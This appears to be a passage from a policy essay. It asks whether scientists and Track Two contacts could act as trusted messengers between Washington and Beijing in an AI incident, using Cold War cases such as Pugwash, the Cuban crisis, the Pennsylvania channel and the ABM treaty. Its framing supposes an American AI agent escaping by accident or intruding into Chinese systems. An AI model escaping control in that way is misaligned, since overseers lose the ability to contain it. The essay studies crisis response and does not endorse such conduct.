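On the same figures, a government might choose its most trusted messenger to carry a lie. If the intrusion was an attack, a false denial from the foreign ministry raises the Chinese estimate of an accident from 30% to 34%, while one relayed by the evaluator raises it to 67%. Soviet leaders used a trusted messenger this way when they sent the Kennedy administration false assurances about Cuba through the intelligence officer Georgi Bolshakov. A careful recipient would allow for this possibility. If the Chinese think Washington would work harder to deceive or pressure the evaluator because Beijing trusts them, and so double the assumed rate of false messages to 40%, their estimate of an accident rises only to about 50%.

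Wheeler and his colleague Marcus Holmes use the term "fake bonding" for cases in which one or both leaders pretend to be friends in order to exploit the relationship. Wheeler raises the possibility that the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, faked his admiration for Donald Trump to win concessions, though he says the evidence is inconclusive. Yoder points out that hostile states often have strong reasons to appear friendly, because it helps them avoid opposition until they are better placed to exploit the other side.

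The usual reply is that repeated dealings discourage deception. If the Chinese catch the evaluator's institute in a lie, they will treat its next message like any other official statement. The next time an American agent really escapes by accident, a truthful message will raise their estimate only to 34%, instead of 67%. A government that expects many more accidents therefore has good reason not to lie. Repeated dealings also create occasions when one side could take advantage of the other and does not. Reagan's administration did not match Gorbachev's concessions, but it did not exploit them or gloat about them either, and Wheeler and his co-authors think this restraint was enough to encourage Gorbachev to make more.

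This reply assumes that the other side will discover the lie and that the liar cares about later dealings. Both assumptions are reasonable for small incidents that happen every few months and leave logs. They are much weaker if the intrusion begins a war, since a government that has decided to fight gains little from being believed next year. The person who loses trust may also not be the one who lied. Wheeler asks how much Sharif knew of his army's plans for Kargil, and whether he was the army's prisoner, but Vajpayee felt betrayed regardless. An evaluator whose government used them to pass on a lie could lose all their friends in Beijing without knowingly saying anything false.

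## Scientists as messengers in Cold War crises

In the hospital case, the evaluator would have to act as a messenger, someone who can get a particular message to the other government and have a person with authority listen to it within hours or days. By contrast, a scientist trying to persuade foreign colleagues that a weapon is a bad idea can take years and doesn't need an immediate response. American scientists made this kind of argument about missile defence to Soviet colleagues long before the two governments limited it in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but that isn't evidence that the same scientists could have stopped a war in a few days.

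Most of the evidence about messengers involves the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war that called on scientists to meet. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Canada, in a conference paid for by the businessman Cyrus Eaton. The physicist Joseph Rotblat ran the organisation until 1973. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalls that participants represented only themselves and met without journalists. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, add that participants came by invitation only, and that some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference by 1967. This was Track Two contact, and the participants discussed disarmament instead of working on a shared technical task, so Pugwash only partly resembles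 routine technical cooperation. But Rotblat thinks the first meeting succeeded because most participants were physicists who knew one another's research and trusted one another's scientific integrity.

Governments on both sides tried to use these contacts for their own ends. In 1960 the leader of the Soviet group, Alexander Topchiev, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat thought the congress was a propaganda exercise and got the request turned down. Topchiev later thanked him privately for opposing it, because Pugwash would be useless as a channel if it lost its credibility in the West. According to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*), some American delegates kept in close touch with the White House to improve their standing with foreign colleagues. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade some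 government advisers to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes found the Soviet Union building nuclear missile bases in Cuba, and on 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island. Pugwash was well placed to help because its members had met only weeks earlier, in Cambridge in August and in London in September (Dyson, *Pugwash 1962*, 1962).

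Pugwash History, a blog about the organisation, quotes two accounts of what happened next. In the first, from his own 1972 history, Rotblat says he called an emergency meeting of influential American and Soviet scientists and spent several days almost continuously on the telephone to Washington and Moscow. The meeting needed approval at the highest level in both countries, which he says came very quickly, and the scientists agreed to gather in London within a few days. The crisis then ended, making the meeting unnecessary. Rotblat concedes that nobody can say how useful it would have been, but he thinks the ability to plan it at such short notice shows the importance of the channel.

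His account supports premise 4, that officials can reach these people in an emergency and their governments let them speak. It is not evidence for or against premise 5, because no message between the governments passed through the scientists and no government decided anything differently. The support for premise 4 also depends on his own report of the calls he made.

The second account, published in the Financial Times in February 1989, goes much further. The newspaper reported that American scientists had urged negotiation and that a message had gone to the Soviet side through British colleagues in Pugwash. The message reportedly offered to withdraw American missiles from near the Turkish–Soviet border if the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba. If this is true, Pugwash carried the central bargain of the crisis.

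There are good reasons to doubt this claim. Rotblat was secretary-general at the time and would probably have known of such a message, but he did not make the claim in 1972, and his 2001 article does not mention Cuba. Historians can also trace the bargain through other channels. On 27 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. That night the president sent his brother Robert Kennedy to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, with a secret promise to remove them, as Fursenko and Naftali (1995) recount in *Using KGB Documents*.

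Pugwash History leaves open whether both accounts could be true and calls for more research in the two countries' archives. Both could be true if a scientist mentioned Turkey to a Soviet colleague during one of those telephone calls. This would have been only a suggestion, since no scientist had the authority to offer to remove American missiles, and other people were making similar suggestions that week.

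One of them was Russell, who acted alone and in public. On 23 October he telegraphed Kennedy, calling the blockade a threat to human survival, and asked Khrushchev not to let it provoke him. Khrushchev replied the next day in a long letter that the Soviet news agency Tass broadcast to the world. He promised to take no reckless decisions and proposed a summit. Khrushchev had also answered an open letter from Russell in 1957, but the two men had never worked together, and no government had authorised Russell to speak.

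Seckel (1984) argues in *Russell and the Cuban missile crisis* that Russell let Khrushchev retreat without losing face. On the night of 24 October Averell Harriman, a senior American diplomat, telephoned one of Kennedy's advisers and cited Khrushchev's reply to Russell as evidence that he wanted a way out. Khrushchev mentioned Russell in a private letter to Kennedy two days later. U Thant, then acting Secretary-General of the United Nations, wrote in his memoirs that Russell's pleading was part of the reason Khrushchev responded well to the UN's own appeal. Russell's biographer Ronald Clark found no evidence that Russell affected events.

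Seckel's evidence best supports the claim that Khrushchev found Russell useful. Russell, a famous Western critic of the United States, gave him an occasion to sound reasonable in public, and officials in Washington noticed. The evidence is weaker that Russell gave Khrushchev the idea of a trade involving Turkey. In the passage Seckel quotes from the telegram of 26 October, Russell asks for a one-sided gesture and gives the example of abandoning the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet bloc's military alliance, in return for American moves in Turkey, Iran, West Germany and Britain. Russell also implied in his book that his last telegram, on 28 October, had brought about the Soviet withdrawal, but Robert Kennedy had already made his offer to Dobrynin by then.

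Russell also did not have influence with both sides. In a public reply, Kennedy suggested that he direct his attention to the burglars rather than to those who had caught them. Russell later regretted the tone of his telegram to Kennedy and admitted that its directness made it unlikely to have much effect.

### Vietnam, 1967

Five years later, two Frenchmen with a Pugwash connection did carry messages between the United States and North Vietnam, which were at war and had no diplomatic relations. North Vietnam refused to talk until the Americans stopped bombing, and the United States refused to stop without a promise in return. According to Hershberg (2024), in *International Peace Initiatives*, outsiders made hundreds of attempts to break this deadlock, most of them hopeless. American officials code-named the Frenchmen's attempt Pennsylvania.

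In June 1967, Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the State Department, attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris. There he met Herbert Marcovich, a French scientist, and through the same contacts he met Raymond Aubrac, a former leader of the French Resistance. Aubrac was an old friend of North Vietnam's president, Ho Chi Minh, who had once stayed with him in Paris. Marcovich and Aubrac offered to take a message to Hanoi.

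This friendship made the channel possible, and it had nothing to do with science. Pugwash connected Aubrac with the Americans and perhaps gave him some of his motivation. He had turned down earlier requests to get involved. In a 2004 interview, quoted in Pugwash History's *Raymond Aubrac and Pugwash* (2012), he said that the Pugwash scientists had impressed him very much, but also that any normal person would have agreed.

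Brigham's *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam* describes how the channel was approved. Kissinger reported the offer to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, with a copy to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who was looking for a negotiated way out of the war. President Lyndon Johnson thought the proposal was another blind alley, but McNamara persisted, and Johnson let him go ahead as long as nothing embarrassed the United States.

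On 24 July Aubrac and Marcovich arrived in Hanoi with an American proposal. The United States would stop bombing if North Vietnam gave a confidential assurance that it would stop sending forces into key areas of the South. Once the North had acted, the Americans would freeze their own troop numbers and talks could begin. Ho's meeting with the visitors was mostly ceremonial, but his prime minister, Pham Van Dong, discussed the proposal with them. He insisted that North Vietnam could not negotiate under bombing, but said Washington need not announce a halt publicly, which would have spared Johnson some trouble at home.

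Kissinger met the two men again in Paris on 17 and 18 August and gave them a new message. The United States would stop bombing if this would "lead promptly to productive discussions" and if the North Vietnamese would "not take advantage" of the halt. According to telegrams summarised in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Frenchmen objected to the second "if" because they thought it would sound too much like a condition to Hanoi. They proposed a phrase that Kissinger translated as "with the understanding that". He recommended the change, and the State Department approved it by 18 August.

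This is the clearest example in these cases of a messenger adding something a telegram could not. The Frenchmen had met Pham Van Dong three weeks earlier, so they could judge how he would interpret a particular word. A joint test might similarly help AI evaluators judge how their counterparts would interpret phrases such as "loss of control".

On the same day, 18 August, Johnson approved heavier bombing. He had also authorised a ten-day halt around Hanoi, to begin on 24 August, when the two Frenchmen were due to return. But from 20 August American aircraft struck North Vietnam for four days. On the day the two men were to leave Paris, they flew more than 200 sorties, the most on any day of the war so far. Officials explained that bad weather had delayed raids planned for earlier in the month. The North Vietnamese government accused Johnson of using the promised pause as cover for escalation.

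Messages continued to pass through Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris, until October. Kissinger was eager to meet Bo in person, but the North Vietnamese kept putting him off. On 29 September Johnson announced a version of the August terms in a speech in San Antonio, Texas, and they became known as the San Antonio formula. North Vietnam still regarded them as conditions and rejected them. In January 1968 it launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across the South.

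Historians disagree about why the channel failed. Brigham blames the August raids, which gave opponents of negotiation in Hanoi proof that the United States was not serious. Hershberg thinks that North Vietnam had little interest in talks by then because it was secretly building up its forces for the Tet Offensive, and that it strung the Americans along. The months of delay in Paris fit either explanation, since they came after the raids. Aubrac recalled that Pham Van Dong thought the attempt would have succeeded a year earlier. In a 1996 interview quoted in Pugwash History's *McNamara on Pugwash Role in Vietnam* (2009), McNamara said that the Americans had been clumsy and that perhaps there had been nothing in it anyway.

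The messengers were not to blame for how little the channel achieved. *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, compares the intermediaries of 1967 and 1968. It judges the Romanians to be very poor reporters who missed the difference between talks and negotiations, but the participants in the Pennsylvania channel to be very careful and accurate. The two Frenchmen plainly wanted the bombing to stop, but the study found no sign that this had distorted their reports. Even so, the channel did little beyond clarifying the words about not taking advantage, and later American statements made those unclear again.

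Pennsylvania therefore shows that trust in a messenger is different from trust in the government that sends the message, a distinction that the argument about emergencies tends to blur. Both governments took the channel seriously, and neither appears to have thought that the Frenchmen were lying. But Hanoi distrusted Johnson, and the Frenchmen could do no more than report his position accurately. Changing "if" to "with the understanding that" made no difference for the same reason. North Vietnam could see the bombers and could tell that the condition was still there.

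It was also far too slow for an intrusion that officials have to judge overnight. About four months passed between the meeting in Paris and the last exchanges, which is quick for a peace negotiation in a long war.

### Messengers who were not scientists

Other go-betweens from the same years help show how much of this was specific to scientists. John Scali, a television reporter for ABC News, had been meeting on and off for over a year with Aleksandr Feklisov, who ran the Washington station of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Over lunch on 26 October, during the Cuban crisis, they discussed a settlement in which the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States would promise not to invade. Each man later insisted that the other had proposed it.

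Rusk thought the idea was the first concrete Soviet offer. That evening he sent Scali back to say that the American government saw real possibilities in it. Kennedy believed that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev personally. But Fursenko and Naftali, who read the KGB's files, found that the Soviet leadership knew nothing about the conversation. Feklisov waited until after the second meeting to report, and his cable reached Moscow almost 17 hours after the lunch began. It then sat in the KGB chairman's office for four hours. By the time the foreign ministry received a copy, Khrushchev had already sent his next letter to Kennedy.

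The two men could reach each other within minutes, but one government mistook their private conversation for an official proposal and the other did not know about it. An evaluator who telephones a friend in Beijing on their own initiative could cause the same confusion. Rotblat, by his own account, avoided this risk by seeking approval in both capitals first. But an approved message can still be false, as were the assurances about Cuba that Bolshakov passed on from his superiors.

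Professional diplomats had mixed results in Vietnam. In 1966 a Polish and an Italian diplomat ran a channel that the Americans called Marigold, which got further than Pennsylvania. Hershberg established from Polish and Vietnamese sources that Hanoi had agreed to direct talks in Warsaw. American aircraft then bombed the Hanoi area in early December, despite Polish warnings, and the talks never took place. Scholars still dispute whether they would have achieved anything. This episode, eight months before the August raids, suggests that Pennsylvania would have failed even with different messengers.

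One message that did work came in the spring of 1965, when the Chinese government let Washington know that it did not want a war but would fight if the Americans extended their bombing to Chinese territory. Beijing had tried Pakistan, Tanzania and Indonesia as messengers, but Britain was the most effective. Hershberg writes that Johnson limited the escalation accordingly and calls this a rare diplomatic success. The warning was short, and China had fought the United States in Korea little more than a decade earlier, so Johnson had reason to believe it whoever delivered it.

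### Counting the cases

Scientists or their associates tried to act as messengers in three documented cases: Rotblat's planned meeting, Russell's telegrams and Pennsylvania. Russell was a philosopher, and Aubrac mattered because of his friendship with Ho. Pennsylvania is the only case in which a private messenger demonstrably carried one government's proposal to another with the sender's approval. None of the three can be shown to have changed the outcome of a crisis. At most, the record shows that Pennsylvania prompted Johnson to state his terms publicly, which Hershberg says moved the peace process forward only slightly, and that Russell may have made Khrushchev's retreat a little easier.

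Three cases are too few to prove that the method fails. Even if such contacts changed the outcome a third of the time, three independent attempts would all fail about 30% of the time. Rotblat's meeting never took place, so it hardly counts as a trial.

How people remember these contacts matters more than how few there were. Kraft and Sachse observe that participants wrote much of the early history of Pugwash and highlighted what they saw as its successes. Clavarino, one of the historians in the 2019 forum, notes that many of the works on Pugwash are by Rotblat. If, hypothetically, scientists tried to pass messages in 20 crises and succeeded in two, their success rate would be 10%. But if participants recorded both successes and only three of the 18 failures, a reader would find two successes in five attempts and conclude that the method works 40% of the time.

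Claims about Pugwash's role have also grown. Rotblat described a meeting on the Cuban crisis that became unnecessary, and 17 years later a newspaper claimed that Pugwash had delivered the missile offer. British Pugwash (2025) states in a booklet that links between American and Russian scientists gave the two governments an unofficial channel during the crisis. It also credits Pugwash with a part in ending the Vietnam War, though McNamara wrote that the vast majority of the war's deaths came after the Pennsylvania initiative failed.

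Honest mistakes can also make a back channel look more influential than it was. In a 1996 interview, McNamara called the San Antonio formula the foundation of the Paris peace talks and dated Johnson's speech to March 1968, two months before the talks opened. Johnson actually gave the speech in September 1967, and the Tet Offensive came between it and the talks. Nguyen Khac Huynh, a former North Vietnamese official, agreed with McNamara that Pennsylvania had prepared the way for Paris, so the claim may be partly right. But he too was speaking in hindsight, in a dialogue between former enemies about missed chances.

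The story of Scali and Feklisov is the most instructive because historians eventually checked it against Soviet files. Hilsman, a former State Department official, made it public in 1964, and for 25 years most people assumed that the Kremlin had used Feklisov to float a settlement. KGB records contradicted this. No comparable Soviet file has confirmed Rotblat's account of 1962, and North Vietnamese records on Pennsylvania are still incomplete.

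A success could also have gone unrecorded. Officials who used an unofficial channel had reasons to keep quiet about it, and Pugwash avoided publicity. If one of Rotblat's calls in October 1962 did make somebody in Moscow hesitate, there would be evidence of that only if the person who took the call wrote it down.

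## When scientists' agreement did and did not restrain governments

Scientists who argued with foreign colleagues about the merits of a weapon have a somewhat better record than the go-betweens in Cuba and Vietnam. They worked by persuasion, which here means the route from agreement among experts to a changed government decision. It has four steps:

1. Experts in one country put an argument to colleagues in another.
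2. The foreign colleagues accept it.
3. Those colleagues have access to leaders at home, or to people whom leaders trust.
4. The leaders adopt the argument and decide differently because of it.

The evidence usually gets weaker from one step to the next, because scientists often wrote down what they told each other but leaders seldom wrote down why they agreed. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) also lists the privacy of the conferences as an obstacle for historians. The best example for tracing all four steps is the campaign against missile defence before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

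### The argument against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is an interceptor meant to destroy a nuclear missile in flight. By January 1964 the Soviet Union had started building a system of them around Moscow. A group of American scientists thought such defences would make both countries less safe.

Missile defences raised two concerns. The first was an arms race, because the cheapest response to a defence that can stop 100 warheads is to build at least 100 more. The second was that defences could give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose, with invented figures, that each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 100. If one side strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's warheads on the ground, its defence can stop the remaining 100, and it escapes retaliation. Without the defence, those 100 warheads would land, which ought to deter almost any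 leader. Both sides can work this out, so each has a reason to fire first.

Pugwash gave the Americans their first chance to make this case to Soviet colleagues, but *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996), a study for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, found that they also needed a smaller, more effective format. Participants in the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow had proposed a joint study group, which Americans usually called the Soviet–American Disarmament Study, or the Doty group, after the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. The Ford Foundation began funding it in 1963, and Doty chaired it until it ended in 1975, according to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' note on the group's archive.

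In December 1967 seven Americans met ten Soviet colleagues in Moscow for three days. The minutes, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, record the Americans' arguments. Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the arms race had a ratchet that let it move forward but not back. Jerome Wiesner, formerly Kennedy's science adviser, said nobody could build a reliable defence but trying would still unsettle the other side. He wanted each country to keep only 100 to 200 rockets. He thought that at that level a government could misjudge its rival's numbers by a wide margin and still be sure of its own deterrent.

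### What the Soviet scientists accepted

von Hippel (1989), an American physicist active in arms control, names two senior Soviet scientists whom the Americans won over in conversations that began in 1964. They were Lev Artsimovich, head of the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Matthew Evangelista, whose book *Unarmed Forces* is the fullest study of the case, collected evidence that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after put this down to informal meetings in between.

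Most of this testimony comes from Americans describing their own success, but some comes from the Soviet side. In 1983 a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether its members still opposed missile defence. According to von Hippel's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013), they recalled in the letter that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists that defences were futile. The committee wanted help against President Reagan's new missile defence plan, so it had some reason to give the Americans generous credit.

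By 1967 the Soviet participants were themselves asking to discuss how to reduce missile defences and keep them thin. But Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Soviet foreign ministry, evidently thought that his own side had done some of the persuading. According to that year's minutes, he said he was pleased to hear the Americans finally talk about offensive and defensive weapons together. He said Soviet proposals had always done so, and that the Americans had sounded very different at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964. Wiesner replied that the Americans had then only begun to assess the effects of missile defence.

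Contact was also irregular. Doty regretted at the same meeting that the two sides had not kept in close touch for three years. An intelligence report that the National Security Council (1967) circulated in Washington explains part of the gap. Late in 1966 Millionshchikov tried to invite the Americans to Moscow but could not get clearance, which he blamed on the fighting in Vietnam. Approval came the next year "from the top". Meanwhile, according to Evangelista, some Soviet citizens had turned against missile defence by thinking it through themselves and reading American articles, though he considers them unusually independent. Even so, there is strong evidence that American arguments changed the minds of some important Soviet figures, and much better evidence than there is for the next two steps.

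### Access to leaders, and surveillance by them

The Soviet participants were well placed to pass the argument on. One of them, Aleksandr Shchukin, was a radio engineer, a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons production. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* also lists observers who sat at the back and did not speak, including a first deputy defence minister, a colonel general from the General Staff and a KGB colonel. The observers let the Soviet state watch its scientists, but their presence also meant that senior officers heard the American case directly.

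The physicist Richard Garwin, who travelled to Moscow with the group, recalled the surveillance about half a century later in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025). He said that all the Soviet participants sometimes left the room. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, later the Academy's vice-president, assured the Americans that no word would be missed, and they concluded that somebody was recording them.

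The American delegates were not independent of their government either. Once Kissinger was working for President Nixon, Garwin used to talk with him before his trips. In 1967 Kissinger was both one of the seven delegates and a White House consultant. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), officials briefed the group on 5 December. They hoped above all that it would bring the Soviet government to official talks, and they listed Soviet weapons they wanted to learn more about. They also suggested that, if anyone asked about American missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), the delegates could say these were a response to uncertainty about Soviet missile defences. Three weeks later, when Shchukin asked, the American analyst George Rathjens told him much the same. Rathjens probably believed it, but Shchukin had no way to tell whether he was hearing Rathjens's own judgement or a message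 from the American government.

It is much less clear whether the scientists' argument reached the Soviet leadership. Doty (1967) admitted in a letter to McNamara that his group could not be sure how its channel connected to Soviet decision-makers. According to a CIA comment attached to the 1967 intelligence report, Soviet scientists favoured arms talks but complained that the military had the "inside track" to the ear of Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister. Evangelista shows that Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional connections to Kosygin and to the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, but he found very little evidence that they appealed to either man directly. Soviet secrecy could explain the lack of evidence, so this gap does not count heavily against his account.

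### Why the Soviet leaders agreed

The 1972 treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, later cut to one, which was too few to protect a whole country. Kubbig gives the scientists much of the credit, arguing that Pugwash and the Doty group radically changed the Soviet leaders' position and taught them an approach to arms control that had been alien to them. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that a national group of American experts developed the ideas, the American government chose them as its basis for negotiation, and they then spread to the Soviet Union. Kubbig treats contact between scientists as essential, but Adler's account leaves open that American diplomats could have delivered the ideas without it.

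On 16 January 1964 William Foster, director of the US arms control agency, suggested to Soviet Ambassador Dobrynin over lunch that both countries could give up large missile defences. Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), add that Foster put the cost of a system at $15–20 billion or more. So the Soviet government had heard an official American proposal, and an argument about the cost of missile defences, in the same month that its leading Pugwash scientist was still a sceptic.

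Cost is one of three rival explanations for the Soviet decision. An American official who briefed Doty's group thought that Kosygin was conscious of costs, but was not at all sure that Brezhnev or the military were. A second explanation is that the technology did not work. In 1966 Spurgeon Keeny of the White House staff wrote that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm the Moscow system (Unredacted, *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites*, 2017). The system's designers had prepared for only six or seven incoming missiles. The third is that Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms agreement with Washington for its own sake and could give up missile defence to get one.

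Evangelista argues that none of these was decisive. Much depends on whether Soviet leaders still had faith in missile defence when the talks began. If they had already lost it, they gave up almost nothing by signing a treaty and would probably have signed without hearing from any scientist. If they were still hopeful, they needed a reason to stop, and the most likely one is the argument about stability. The Soviet government did use that argument in public and in private talks with Americans, but it may have done so only because the argument appealed to Americans.

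The surviving evidence does not settle the question. Someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should put the chance that the scientists were necessary at no more than 50%. American officials might have persuaded hopeful leaders by themselves, which lowers the chance further. If the officials had a one-in-three chance of doing so, the chance that the scientists were necessary falls to about 33%.

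Scientists influenced the American government more visibly, though they didn't need foreign contacts to do so. Hans Bethe and Garwin published a critique of missile defence in *Scientific American* in March 1968. The following year Nixon and Kissinger proposed a limited system called Safeguard. According to the National Security Archive, strong opposition in Congress, supported by influential scientists, combined with the arms talks to force Nixon to cut back his plans. By 1970 Congress would pay only to defend a few missile bases. Kissinger had not originally intended the strict limits in the treaty.

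### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

Two decades later, scientists from both countries moved from discussion to a shared technical task, which was closer to joint testing than anything Pugwash did. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced a halt to nuclear tests and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt. Velikhov, by then an adviser to Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that a private Western organisation could verify one. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had been pursuing a similar idea.

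The Council and the Soviet Academy signed an agreement in May 1986. By July an American team had taken 20 tons of equipment to Kazakhstan and set up the first of three seismic stations near the main Soviet test site. Seismologists could already detect small explosions from far away. In 1979 a network in Norway had picked up a half-kiloton chemical blast at the same site from about 4,000 kilometres away, during an earthquake in the Pacific. The stations added proof that the Soviet government would let foreigners take measurements close to the site. Many members of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, disliked the idea. Gorbachev wondered aloud whether to let the project proceed, and Velikhov, by his own account to von Hippel, answered that the Americans had already arrived.

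Von Hippel and Cochran say that the measurements changed opinion in Congress. Cochran recalls that a few moderate Democrats came to support a testing moratorium after he and his colleagues briefed them. The House of Representatives then passed a resolution calling on both countries to halt testing for a year if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections. Reagan resisted a moratorium, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, did too at first, but in 1992 Bush signed a spending bill that required one. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September of that year.

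Both witnesses took part in the project, and the order of events limits what they can claim for it. Gorbachev had stopped testing a year before the stations were in place, so the scientists helped him show that he had stopped rather than persuading him to stop. The American moratorium came six years after the stations, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and the case for new warheads was weaker anyway. The project most likely removed one objection to ending tests, that nobody could check, but the argument continued for other reasons.

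### What scientists did not stop

Missile defence drew attention partly because the proposed limits on it succeeded, but the scientists' failure to win limits on other weapons mattered more. At the Moscow meeting the Americans described MIRVs as part of the arms race they wanted to end, yet both countries deployed them in the 1970s. The scientists' method of counting launchers contributed a little to this. Wiesner saw that it would count a missile with several warheads the same as a missile with one, but he thought launchers were the only thing the two sides could feasibly count. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons also limited launchers, so each government could keep adding warheads without breaking it.

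Biological weapons were a worse failure. When Wiesner talked about deep cuts in missiles, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked whether a country that had refused to sign a ban on chemical weapons would agree to such cuts. Wiesner answered that nobody could inspect chemical and biological weapons. The two governments still signed a convention banning biological weapons in 1972, without inspections. The Soviet Union secretly continued its programme, as Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged twenty years later. The Doty group went on meeting until 1975, and Pugwash for long after that. The Doty group mainly discussed missile defence, so this case does not directly test how persuasive it was. But it shows that a government can commit a large violation during years of friendly contact between senior scientists, most of whom may know nothing about it.

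The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years. Kubbig warned in 1996 that the Clinton administration and Congress were putting it in grave danger, and President George W. Bush took the United States out of it in 2002. Many American physicists still thought missile defence a bad idea, but the government no longer needed their agreement or Moscow's. Like the institutions Peter Haas describes, the treaty depended on the support of powerful states.

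### What the successes had in common

Kubbig identifies three conditions for the scientists' success on missile defence. They raised the issue as it was becoming important, built lasting networks, and looked for interests both sides shared. The seismic project met all three, since Velikhov had known American physicists for years and Gorbachev was looking for a way to prove his good faith.

Scientists also seem to need access to leaders, but they can pass on mistakes through it as easily as good advice. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, recalled that Velikhov told Gorbachev in 1987 that instruments could detect nuclear warheads on ships from miles away. Velikhov had not checked the claim. Several specialists signed a letter explaining that the method could not work, but it never reached Gorbachev, who had announced the breakthrough to the world. In 1989 Soviet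 and American teams tested detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. The method Velikhov had recommended failed, while a neutron detector on a helicopter worked at up to 70 metres.

The leaders also had to want something close to what the scientists proposed. After the Black Sea experiment, Cochran told General Colin Powell that Soviet officials would remove nuclear warheads from surface ships, without verification, if the United States did the same. Powell said no. Two years later the Soviet Union was breaking up, and in that changed political situation Bush and Gorbachev took nearly the same step, ordering nuclear cruise missiles off their ships and submarines.

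These conditions come from a few cases that historians chose partly because something came of them, so they are better evidence of how persuasion can work than of how often it does. Even the successes were slow. The missile defence treaty came eight years after the first conversations on the subject, and the American moratorium came six years after the first seismic station. Persuasion could therefore help in an emergency only if it had already led the two governments to agree on something.

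Politics could also delay an agreement that experts on both sides wanted. Johnson pressed for arms talks during his last two years in office, but Soviet leaders linked them to Vietnam and the Middle East. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, on the eve of an announcement of formal talks.

### Two claims about recent Track Two talks

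In September 2026 two former American officials credited unofficial, or Track Two, talks with recent agreements between Washington and Beijing, according to *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report published by KPBS. Direct talks between the two militaries had stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council at the time, says the Americans used Track Two meetings to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks, and then negotiated in formal channels. At Woodside in 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the military dialogue.

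Her account is specific, and she was in a position to know, but it is modest. She describes a government using Track Two as a back channel to try out its own ideas through private experts, not scientists persuading either government. She does not say that the talks would have stayed frozen without it. Since the ideas concerned the form of the dialogue, the two leaders could have wanted to resume the dialogue for their own reasons and used the private meetings only to save time.

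Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in Track Two talks on military AI, goes further and says that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". This implies that all four steps of persuasion happened and that nothing else would have worked. The subject did come up in private before it came up between presidents, but so did missile defence. Shanahan does not say which Chinese participants changed their minds or whom they told. Both governments may already have been willing to sign the statement, because it required neither to give up a weapon or accept an inspection.

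Shanahan and Beran both have a stake in the answer. Shanahan is judging his own work, and Beran is the incoming president of the National Committee on US–China Relations, which runs several Track Two dialogues. Their accounts still count as evidence, but they need outside support, as Rotblat's account of the Cuban crisis does. A Chinese official's account would be stronger evidence, as would a draft traceable from a private meeting to the official text.

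Scott Kennedy, who runs economic dialogues with Chinese experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says in the same report that such talks can gain time and prepare for official contact, but that they need some support from both governments and cannot replace leadership. Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration takes less interest in the talks than its predecessors did.

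## Agreed procedures and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

At the Moscow summit of May 1972, which also produced the missile defence treaty, US Secretary of the Navy John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The agreement, much less famous than the treaty, set rules for warships and military aircraft that meet on or over the high seas.

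The agreement relies on procedural trust, which means trust in a rule and a routine. A captain can expect a rival ship to keep clear without having any opinion of its captain, because the rule requires it, ships have mostly obeyed the rule before, and his navy can complain at a scheduled meeting if this one does not. If this kind of trust were enough in an AI emergency, premise 1, lasting ties between people, would matter much less, because an official in Beijing could act on a warning from a stranger.

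### Rules for ships that meet at sea

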